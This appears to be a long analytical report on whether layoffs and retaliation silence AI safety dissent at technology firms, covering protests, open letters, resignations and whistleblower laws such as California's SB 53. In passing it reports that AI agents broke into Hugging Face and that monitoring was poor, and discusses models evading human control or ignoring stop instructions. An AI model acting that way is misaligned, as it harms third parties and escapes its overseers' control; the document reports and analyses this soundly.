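In the summer of 2026, the news site Futurism found that this agency had been pitching stories to journalists under the names of publicists who didn't exist. Its founder confirmed that 15 of the names were invented, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026). She called it a temporary measure. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports that she said the agency had bought ready-made email accounts, with names and pictures, after a problem with its own domain a few months earlier. But journalists found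 such pitches in their inboxes dating from 2025. This doesn't show that the agency made up its survey, but it gives us less reason to trust the results.

The reasons respondents gave are more informative than the 82%, if they are genuine. Asked why they had stayed silent, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity or vesting. Neither is a fear of layoffs as such. Someone mainly worried about layoffs might have chosen equity, since people can also lose unvested shares in a layoff, but the answers don't distinguish this from a fear of being fired for speaking up.

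Fear of blacklisting weakens the argument that AI safety staff are too sought after to be silenced, since a blacklisted researcher couldn't move to a rival. The survey doesn't measure how likely blacklisting is, but people who believe in it will behave as if they had poor job prospects elsewhere, even when companies are competing to hire them.

Fear of retaliation also appears in a survey by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output at work. Three in ten said they didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation. Respondents use AI rather than build it, and some who felt unsafe may still have reported problems. Writer also stands to gain if companies worry about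 unreliable AI tools and think its own are better.

A more careful survey is under way. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on legal protection for AI employees, developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, which should make the answers more honest because staff gain nothing by making their employer look better or worse. But without comparing companies, or asking the same people before and after layoffs, it will be hard to tell whether the layoffs made anyone speak up less.

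## Whether dissent at technology firms fell after the cuts began

The surveys of AI workers started after the big layoffs did, so they can't tell us whether staff used to speak up more. Petitions, open letters and public resignations go back further. They are a poor stand-in for internal safety dissent, because most objections never leave the company, but the three views do predict different patterns in them:

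- If fear of losing a job keeps staff silent, dissent should have fallen across the industry after late 2022, when the big cuts began, and fallen furthest at the companies that cut most.
- If AI safety staff are too sought after to be silenced, dissent should have fallen among ordinary engineers and held up among researchers at AI developers.
- If firing critics matters more than layoffs, dissent should fall at a company after it fires some of them, whatever is happening to jobs elsewhere.

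A fall in protest is weak evidence of a fall in safety dissent, because many of the best-known episodes of dissent were political protests about a company's customers. An employer that fires someone for occupying an office may be as willing as before to hear that a model ignores instructions. But a crackdown on protest could also discourage safety complaints, since staff often use the same message boards and meetings for both.

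### Google before the cuts

In early 2018, Google staff learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees, or one in twenty, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen resigned over it. In June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. It then published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

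That November, about 20,000 Google staff, or one in five, walked out of offices around the world. The *New York Times* had reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, who created Android, $90 million when he left, although the company had found a sexual misconduct complaint against him credible. Rubin denied the misconduct. A week after the walkout, Google stopped forcing staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration instead of court.

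The walkout was not about unsafe products. The Maven letter is closer to safety dissent because its signatories worried that the technology might help kill people, but they objected to the customer's purpose rather than to a fault only they could see.

Protest was already risky in these years. Two organisers of the walkout, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, said in 2019 that Google had retaliated against them, which it denied, and both left that year. In December 2020, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in a dispute over a research paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. More than 2,000 Google staff then signed a letter supporting her. Her removal led to more dissent, at least at first, at a time when jobs were plentiful and her colleagues were angry.

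The year 2018 is a misleading baseline because it was probably the high point of protest at Google. Almost any later year would look quiet by comparison, even if layoffs had no effect.

### Protests during the cuts

In 2024, Google fired more than 50 workers who it said had taken part in protests against its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, the Daily Herald reports. Some of the protesters had occupied offices, and Google said they had made colleagues feel threatened. Around the same time, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff not to use the company as a "personal platform" or to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics."

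Microsoft had once been more accommodating to protesters. In 2020, it sold its stake in an Israeli facial recognition start-up after thousands of employees and activists protested. In February 2025, it removed at least five protesters from a staff meeting with its chief executive, Satya Nadella. In April, it fired two employees soon after they interrupted an event where Nadella and Bill Gates were appearing. In August, it fired four more people after protesters occupied the office of the company's president.

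So protest continued at Microsoft after the first firings, in a year when the company also cut about 15,000 jobs. This is only weak evidence against the fear view and the view that firing critics silences the rest, because people who interrupt their chief executive on stage presumably expect to be fired, and a few of them can keep a campaign going while thousands of milder critics give up. The campaign also had some success. In September 2025, after the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, the company cut off that unit's access to some services.

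The best evidence of a decline comes from Google. In February 2025, it dropped its commitment not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and staff reacted very differently from how they had to similar news seven years earlier. People at the company told reporters anonymously that its internal message boards were remarkably quiet. One employee, who had unintentionally ended up working for a defence contractor, asked, "Where is the petition?"

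Both the fear view and the firing view predicted this silence, so we can't use it to decide between them. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023 and fired the protesters in 2024. Other things had changed too. Many of the Maven letter's signers had left, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had probably made some of those who remained more willing to do military work. Google had tightened its rules on what staff could discuss at work. Nu Wexler, a consultant who used to work in communications at Google, Twitter and Meta, said technology companies had either strongly discouraged open political discussion or banned it.

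Staff may also have thought that a petition wouldn't work. *Time* reported that in May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed an internal letter asking Google to end its military contracts. They made up about 5% of the laboratory, roughly the same share as had signed the Maven letter across Google. Three months later, some signatories told the magazine that they had received no meaningful response.

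We adapted the reporting model to an engineer who wants to protect other people. If the company fixes every problem it hears about, she speaks up as long as the risk of layoffs is below about 0.53. If it fixes only half of them, that threshold falls to about 0.27, and if it fixes none, she has no reason to speak up even when her job is completely safe. Dissent could therefore fall because managers stopped acting on reports, without anyone becoming more afraid.

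The staff accounts fit both explanations. Gebru told the reporters that people at Google seemed "kind of depressed about the situation and scared." Depression would fit the diary study in Chile, where people whose needs went unmet spoke up less, and fear would fit the reporting model. But Gebru is describing former colleagues at a company that she believes fired her unfairly. Another critic, William Fitzgerald, a former Google employee who works for an advocacy firm, said employers now "feel they can get away with stuff." They may well be right, but people who had stopped caring about these issues would be unlikely to discuss them with Gebru, Fitzgerald or a reporter.

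### The layoff tracker at Pinterest

Early in 2026, Pinterest announced that it would lay off just under 15% of its staff and move resources to AI. Its chief security officer told engineers that the company wouldn't circulate a list of the people leaving, to protect their privacy. Two engineers then wrote scripts to pull the names and locations of the dismissed staff from company systems, and shared the results. Pinterest fired them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pinterest cracks down on dissent, fires engineers for an internal layoff tool*).

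Nobody involved was raising a safety concern, and Pinterest's privacy argument was reasonable, since some people on the list may not have wanted colleagues to know. But to find out whether a layoff singled out critics, staff need to know whom the company chose. In the earlier example, colleagues could notice that six of the 20 people on a safety team had gone only if they knew about all six. Without a list, staff have to rely on rumour, which may make them more or less suspicious than they should be.

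The layoffs also produced a kind of dissent in this case, since the engineers would have had nothing to track without them. The case supports the firing view only in that anyone at Pinterest thinking of building something similar now knows it would get them fired. The chief executive, Bill Ready, reportedly went further at a staff meeting, saying that people "working against the direction of the company" should consider finding another job. An engineer could easily take that as a warning about objections of any kind.

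### Two open letters from AI staff

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

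Six of the thirteen signatories didn't give their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to sign openly was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his employer. This is some of the best evidence that AI staff can be afraid even when they are sought after. OpenAI was hiring quickly and its researchers could have found other jobs, but the four still thought it safer to stay anonymous. Layoffs can't explain their caution, because there weren't any to fear. News had broken less than three weeks earlier that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened former staff with the loss of their vested shares.

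The second letter had many more signatures. On 28 July 2026, staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By September it had more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the most advanced AI development if that became necessary.

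This apparently enormous increase in dissent may be misleading, because the two letters asked for different things from different people. The 2024 signatories wanted their employers to give up some of their power over staff. The 2026 signatories wanted a government to act. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists among them Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's chief executive.

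Signing alongside many others is also safer than objecting alone. If companies had punished ten of the first 1,171 signatories, chosen at random, each signatory would have faced a risk of less than 1%. The support engineer who would be out of work for ten months would then have an expected loss of about $1,300, compared with $3,000 when we assumed a 2% risk for objecting on her own.

The letter appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in probably persuaded some people to sign, but it is unlikely to explain all the signatures. The organisers must have collected most of the first 1,134 before publication, and they cited as their reason AI companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, not an attack by an AI system.

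### The resignations of 2026

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page public letter in which he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most." Two days later, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in the *New York Times* that she had resigned over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She worried that the money at stake would eventually lead OpenAI to break its promise that advertisers wouldn't influence the answers. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* treats both resignations as part of a wave of departures that also included two co-founders of xAI, who left on friendly public terms and didn't raise safety concerns in their farewells.

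The most widely read resignation came in September from Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

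Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Coxon said this meant he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His departure also shows that unvested equity doesn't stop everyone from leaving, though he kept his OpenAI shares.

He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. So he may have had no specific fault to report internally. He objected to the race between the companies, which no manager at Anthropic could have stopped alone.

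Two current Anthropic employees then publicly backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this support from current staff set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones.

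Their posts are the strongest support in the record for the view that sought-after staff can speak freely. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so worrying investors could have cost their colleagues, and probably them, a lot of money. But the posts were also close to the company's own position. Within days, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts who think the companies' warnings are partly an attempt to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. If so, an employee who repeats those warnings isn't necessarily dissenting. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is the part a company would be least likely to include in its marketing.

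On 5 October, Coxon testified to the New York City Council. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) also lists Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, as whistleblowers due to appear. According to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), the former employees described a reckless culture at the companies. The current employees who testified did so on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and stressed their employers' commitment to safety. The Council's speaker invited other current staff to come forward, confidentially if they preferred.

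That same week, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had left the company after three and a half years. He argued that its habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson's essay came out two days after the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, but TechCrunch reported no connection, and he may well have written most of it before then.

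### Who spoke while still employed

The table shows what is publicly known about whether each critic spoke before leaving and whether they had already tried to change things internally.

| Episode | Spoke while employed? | Tried internal channels? | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Five of the thirteen, four of them anonymously | Kokotajlo had urged Altman to put more resources into safety, he told the *New York Times*. Unclear for most others | Firing and other retaliation |
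| Sharma, February 2026 | No | He wrote that he had worked on making Anthropic more transparent internally | Sought after, but he left |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | No | Unclear | Sought after, but she left |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes, over a thousand | Hardly needed, since executives signed too | Sought after, weakly |
| Coxon, September 2026 | No | Unclear, and he named no specific breach | Sought after, but he left |
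| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | Yes, under their own names | Unclear | Sought after |
| Robinson, October 2026 | No | Unclear, though his job involved him in every major launch | None clearly |

Employees who criticised their own employer by name mostly did so as they were leaving. Those who spoke while employed generally signed anonymously, joined a large group or expressed views that their executives had endorsed. This fits the earlier worry that rival offers and wealth make leaving easier than arguing. It doesn't show that people like Coxon and Robinson had been silent inside the company, because outsiders can't tell someone who argued with colleagues for three years before resigning from someone who never objected.

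The internal arguments we know about became public because something went wrong later. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board became public after the company fired him. The two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring at OpenAI became known after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Why more public dissent doesn't settle the question

Public dissent at AI developers clearly grew between 2024 and 2026, while the rest of the industry was making heavy cuts. This is weaker evidence against the view that fear of layoffs suppresses dissent than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring throughout. Layoffs at other companies could worsen their staff's outside options, but the staff had little reason to expect to be laid off themselves. A fair test would look at Meta's AI division, which did cut jobs, or at engineers who work on AI products at Amazon or Microsoft. Few named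 people in those groups have raised safety objections in public. Staff there may have been frightened or had less to object to, or reporters may have been more interested in OpenAI.

The companies also grew. Anthropic had 18 times as many staff in November 2026 as in 2023. If the share of staff who resign publicly had stayed the same, we would expect 18 times as many public resignations. A handful a year at companies with thousands of staff could mean that each person is as likely to speak out as before, or less likely.

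Staff also had more to object to. Suppose that in the invented company, where managers heard 20 concerns a quarter, a series of alarming incidents raises the share of engineers with a concern from 4% to 8%. Suppose also that fear lowers the share of those engineers who speak up from 50% to 35%. Managers now hear 28 concerns a quarter, which makes the company look more open, even though the number of unreported concerns has risen from 20 to 52.

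Public dissent could even rise as internal dissent falls, because people who can't get a hearing inside may decide to resign publicly. We would expect a wave of angry resignations if managers had stopped listening, but also if staff had become bolder in general, and we can't tell the two apart from the public record.

For technology companies in general, I think the record fits a decline in dissent since 2022, and the main evidence is Google's quiet reaction in 2025. The record isn't enough to tell how much of that decline came from layoffs, because Google also fired protesters and restricted discussion during the same period. At AI developers, the record rules out only the strongest version of the fear view, that layoffs elsewhere keep everyone quiet.

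### Data that could settle it

Companies could answer much of the question by comparing how many safety concerns staff raise internally, per employee, before and after a round of cuts. If AI developers keep such counts, they don't routinely publish them.

One company's counts of safety concerns probably wouldn't be enough to show whether dissent fell. Suppose a company hears 20 concerns in one quarter and 16 in the next. Chance alone would often produce a drop of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of a fifth, the company would need about 350 reports before the cuts and 280 after them. At 20 a quarter, it would take more than four years to collect the first 350, and by then the products, staff and managers would have changed. Several large companies would have to pool their figures, or one would have to count smaller everyday objections, such as comments in launch reviews.

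The counts would also need a comparison group, because an alarming incident in the same month as a layoff could change the number of reports. Meta's cuts in October 2025 would have offered one, since they affected its research group FAIR but not TBD Lab. If reports per person fell at FAIR and held steady at TBD Lab, the cuts would be a likely cause. Reports might also fall at FAIR because the people who made them had left, so the comparison should include only people who worked there both before and after the cuts.

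Even with good counts, a researcher can't tell whether a team is staying silent or has nothing to report. The accident studies could use deaths as a check, and the closest equivalent for AI developers would be faults found after a release, whether by users, outside testers or the company itself. For each fault, an investigator with access to internal messages could check whether anyone had noticed it beforehand and whether they had told someone who could act. If, before the cuts, staff reported 30 of the 40 faults they knew about, but afterwards only 20 of 40, that would be strong evidence that they had become more reluctant to speak.

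The investigator would still miss anyone who noticed a fault and never wrote it down, and would need to promise staff that their answers wouldn't reach their managers. But METR and Redwood Research have already done something similar once, when they spent six days in OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face break-in to reconstruct what the AI agents had done. Investigators could use the same kind of access to find out what employees had known.

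## Whether the law protects staff who raise AI safety concerns

A law against retaliation can make speaking up less frightening by discouraging employers from dismissing people who object, or by compensating those they dismiss. The best evidence that such laws work comes from American workplaces in the 1970s to 1990s and concerns hazards unrelated to AI. Staff who build AI now have some protection too, but how much depends on where they work, their job, and how severe they think the danger could be.

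### How limits on retaliation changed workplaces

Under at-will employment, a US employer could once fire a worker for reporting a hazard or claiming compensation for an injury, although the worker had a legal right to do both. State courts began to recognise a "public policy exception", which forbids employers to fire someone for following public policy or refusing to violate it. California's courts adopted it in 1959 to protect employees who refused to commit perjury. Courts extended it in 1973 to workers who claimed compensation and in 1981 to whistleblowers. Johnson and colleagues count one state with the exception in 1970, 15 in 1980 and 42 in 1990.

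This gradual spread allowed a natural experiment. Suppose serious injuries fall from 10 to 8 per 10,000 workers in a state that adopts the exception, and from 10 to 9 over the same years in a neighbouring state that doesn't. The neighbour's fall shows roughly what would have happened anyway, so the exception prevented about one injury per 10,000 workers, not two. The comparison would mislead if courts tended to adopt the exception where work was already getting safer, but Johnson and colleagues found no sign of that in the years before adoption. The timing was also partly luck, because a court needs a suitable case before it can set a precedent.

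As in the studies of accident reports, Johnson and colleagues needed a measure that didn't depend on workers' willingness to report. They counted the inspections that the federal safety regulator must carry out after a death or an accident that hospitalizes three or more workers. They also used separate records of workplace deaths.

Injury rates fell by 11% to 13%, depending on the measure, in states that adopted the exception. Most of the drop came by the following year, and rates stayed lower for at least five years. Johnson and colleagues attribute 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of the exception in the version published in 2024. Employers also seem to have fixed hazards. When inspectors visited workplaces outside construction for reasons unrelated to an accident or complaint, the total severity of the violations they found was about 13% lower.

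The benefit was much larger at unionised workplaces, where injuries fell by about 20%. At other workplaces, the estimated fall ranged from 12% in the simplest analysis to about 1% in the most detailed, and neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. Johnson and colleagues think unions made the difference by telling workers about their rights and helping them file claims. Few AI researchers belong to a union, so the estimates for non-union workplaces are probably the better guide for them.

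Many state legislatures also passed laws against retaliation. Whistleblower statutes were associated with about 8% fewer injuries in the simplest analysis, but the estimate varied with the method. Statutes protecting compensation claims had no detectable effect. Statutes reduced injuries more where workers could seek punitive damages, which punish the employer and come on top of compensation for the worker's losses.

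A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who earns $180,000 a year and spends ten months out of work, and that one in ten such engineers sues and wins. If she can recover only her lost pay, the average dismissal costs the company $15,000 in damages. If courts also award each successful engineer $3 million in punitive damages, the average rises to $315,000. Even that amount may not deter an AI developer that expects to lose far more from a delayed release, although its managers might fear the publicity.

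The study measures injuries, so it can't show how many more people spoke up. The exception also protected compensation claims, which automatically cost the employer money, whereas managers can ignore an engineer's memo about a model without paying anything. Staff in California have had the exception for decades, yet four OpenAI employees signed *A Right to Warn* anonymously in 2024. The letter's signatories objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

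### Limits on non-disclosure agreements

Companies can also quiet staff by contract, as OpenAI did with its exit agreements. Most private employers in the United States now use non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Starting in 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois banned employers from using them to hide illegal conduct at work.

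*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) examined what changed using millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers. Reviews contained more negative information, particularly in industries where nondisclosure agreements were common. The Upjohn Institute reports that the average rating fell by about 6%, mostly because of firms that already had low ratings. Reviewers mentioned harassment 24% more often and wrote about 8% more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros", so they weren't simply writing longer reviews. They also gave 6% more advice to management and revealed more about who they were.

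*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, a working paper by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, notes that the new laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the limits on non-disclosure agreements may not explain the whole effect. People who warn strangers about a bad employer also may not have told their boss anything.

Some evidence suggests that the effects went beyond reviews. In their 2022 draft, the same researchers found that work-related complaints to federal agencies rose. Cheng and colleagues (2025), cited in *Building Human Capital*, found that whistleblowers prompted substantially more safety inspections. An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, reports that after states limited these agreements, workplaces became safer and employers filled vacancies faster. The safety finding fits the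 wrongful-discharge study, in which employers improved conditions once complaints became more likely.

The laws covered illegal conduct, though, and AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than an employer hiding harassment. A researcher may be unable to explain a warning without describing an unreleased model. A law protecting AI staff therefore has to specify what they may warn about and whom they may tell.

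### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, is the first US state law with protections written for whistleblowers at the most advanced AI developers. These protections apply at any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. At these companies, they also cover concerns about dangers from smaller general-purpose models. A company whose models all stay below the threshold is exempt, however capable they are. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

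The law protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The company's activities pose a "specific and substantial" danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The company has broken the law's safety and transparency rules.

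A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

The bar for protection is high. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but no one has reported that the break-in killed anyone or caused $1 billion of damage. An employee who had predicted exactly that break-in might not have qualified for protection unless she also feared something much worse.

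The second type of report can be easier to use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 partly closed this gap by requiring companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who reports that such a company skipped a test promised in its framework is therefore reporting a legal violation, regardless of how large the danger is.

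Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators. It would therefore not have protected Tomek Korbak or Mikita Balesni for talking to METR or other outside safety organisations, if those conversations were why OpenAI fired them.

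The larger companies must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who reported every month on the investigation and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, though not with any officer or director whom the report accuses. All the companies must tell covered employees about their rights. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes this because staff need reminding of them. Telling staff about their rights could have a little of the effect that unions had in the wrongful-discharge study.

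An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask the court for a temporary order during the case, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from raising concerns. An order that gave a researcher her job back might also keep her shares vesting, which could matter more to her than lost salary.

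SB 53's penalties for retaliation are limited. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to publish or follow its safety framework, but this fine doesn't apply to retaliation, and the law's whistleblower rules don't mention punitive damages. However, a dismissed employee can combine an SB 53 claim with others, including one under the public policy exception, which does allow punitive damages.

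### A layoff two months after a warning

Suppose the engineer with three odd test runs works for a covered company in California and emails her release manager about them. He releases the model on time, which breaks no law as far as she knows. Two months later, the company cuts a tenth of its jobs, including hers.

Whether SB 53 protects an employee depends first on her job. Someone who tests whether models obey instructions to stop is probably assessing the risk of losing control of them, so the law should cover her. It may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives accurate answers.

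She must also have told the right person. The release manager counts if he has authority over her, or if he is a covered employee who can investigate or fix the fault. Telling a colleague who meets neither condition doesn't count.

Her concern is the weakest part of her case. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic, even if she turns out to be wrong. Three failures in forty runs, which a colleague blames on the testing software, might not be enough. Her case would be stronger if the model could run unsupervised on other companies' computers, or if the company had promised in its published framework to investigate such failures before release and she had reason to think it hadn't done so.

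If SB 53 protects her email, she then has to show that it was a contributing factor in the company's decision to lay her off. It doesn't have to be the main reason, but she has to show that it more likely than not played a part. The timing helps, but a single case proves little. Better evidence would be:

- when managers drew up the list, since a list that predates her email would nearly end her case
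- who chose the names, and whether they knew about the email
- whether her performance ratings fell after she sent it
- what happened to other people who had raised concerns

Evidence of how the company treated others who objected can be powerful because it could reveal a pattern, but an employee can't see who else objected until her lawyers obtain the company's records. If she reports anonymously, a manager who doesn't know she filed the report can't punish her for it, but if he guesses correctly, she will struggle to prove that he knew.

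Once an employee has shown that her safety email contributed to her layoff, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have laid her off anyway. This is a stricter test than "more likely than not". A company that closed her whole office would probably pass. So would one that cut the three lowest-ranked people in a team of twelve, using reviews written before the email. A company whose manager scored the team on "adaptability" the week after the email would have much more trouble.

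Since 2024, California has also presumed retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain complaints, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Reports of legal violations appear to qualify. SB 53 has no presumption of its own, so an engineer who reported only a danger that broke no law might not benefit, even if her company laid her off two months later.

If there is a 90% chance that her job qualifies, a 40% chance that her concern does and a 50% chance that she can prove the link, she has an 18% chance of winning. If dismissal would cost her $150,000, the chance of full compensation reduces her average loss to $123,000. That is only modest reassurance when she is deciding whether to send the email, though the law might also make her managers more careful about laying her off. She would probably lose even this chance if she accepted severance pay, because companies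 usually ask laid-off staff to give up their right to sue in return.

SB 53 therefore protects ambiguous warnings least, and the accident-reporting model predicts that people who fear for their jobs will stop raising these first.

### The contractor and the product engineer

SB 53 doesn't cover a rater whom GlobalLogic employs to judge a chatbot's answers, because the AI developer doesn't employ her. As GlobalLogic's employee, she can use California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects staff who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. That wouldn't help her much if she complained that the chatbot gives dangerous but lawful medical advice. A self-employed rater would have even less protection. Bommasani and colleagues note that covering contractors would improve accountability but cost developers more, since they might need extra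 reporting channels and legal arrangements.

SB 53 covers a product engineer only if managing the AI risks the law addresses is part of her job. If it isn't, she has no right under SB 53 to use the anonymous channel. General whistleblower law still protects her if she reports that the company broke its own safety framework, but neither law protects her if she reports a fault that breaks no law. This leaves many of the people most at risk of layoffs without protection for such reports.

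The table compares the protection available under five sets of rules, one of which Congress hasn't passed.

| Rules | Cover product engineers? | Cover contractors? | Cover dangers that break no law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, unless they manage serious risks | No | Only potentially catastrophic ones |
| California's general whistleblower law | Yes | Only against the firm that employs them | No |
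| New York's whistleblower law | Yes | Yes, individual contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Proposed US amendment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific |

Since 2022, New York's law, which isn't specific to AI, has protected workers who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also allows punitive damages for deliberate violations, the feature that made statutes effective in the wrongful-discharge study. An engineer with the same three odd runs may therefore have a better case in New York than in San Francisco, where the leading AI developers have their headquarters.

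### Europe's rules

Since August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, which member states have written into national law, has covered breaches of the AI Act, including its requirement that companies with the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former workers. They can report inside the company or to the authorities. They can also go public if nobody acts on a report in time, or if the public is in imminent danger.

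The directive's rules on proof give workers particularly strong protection. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, such as a layoff, courts must presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it had good reasons unconnected with the report. A laid-off engineer wouldn't need to find out who drew up the layoff list.

To be protected by the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employee would normally have to raise a concern about a breach of EU law. The directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules without strictly breaking them, which might help someone who reports a carelessly tested release. Its protection comes from national laws in Europe, so an engineer in California probably couldn't rely on it.

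### The bill in Congress and the threat to state laws

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Existing federal protections mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and few AI safety warnings fall into those categories.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required the danger to be catastrophic. The bill would cover reports made inside or outside the company. Unlike SB 53, it would also stop employers from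 using agreements signed before a dispute arose to force staff into private arbitration.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not finished the bill by early December, so AI staff still had no federal protection of this kind.

Federal action could also remove protection. In December 2025, an executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules override some state AI laws. But neither the order nor the proposal is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. Colorado replaced its AI law in May, but before any court had ruled on lawsuits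 from xAI and the Justice Department. California's and New York's whistleblower rules remain in force.

Congress could change that. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect laws that apply to everyone, so New York's whistleblower law should survive.

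SB 53 is more exposed, even though whistleblowing isn't one of the three areas. If the bill overrode the state's transparency rules, employees could no longer report their company for breaking them. The law would protect them only for reporting catastrophic dangers, and that protection is harder to use. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which would probably avoid this.

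### Leaks and poor performers

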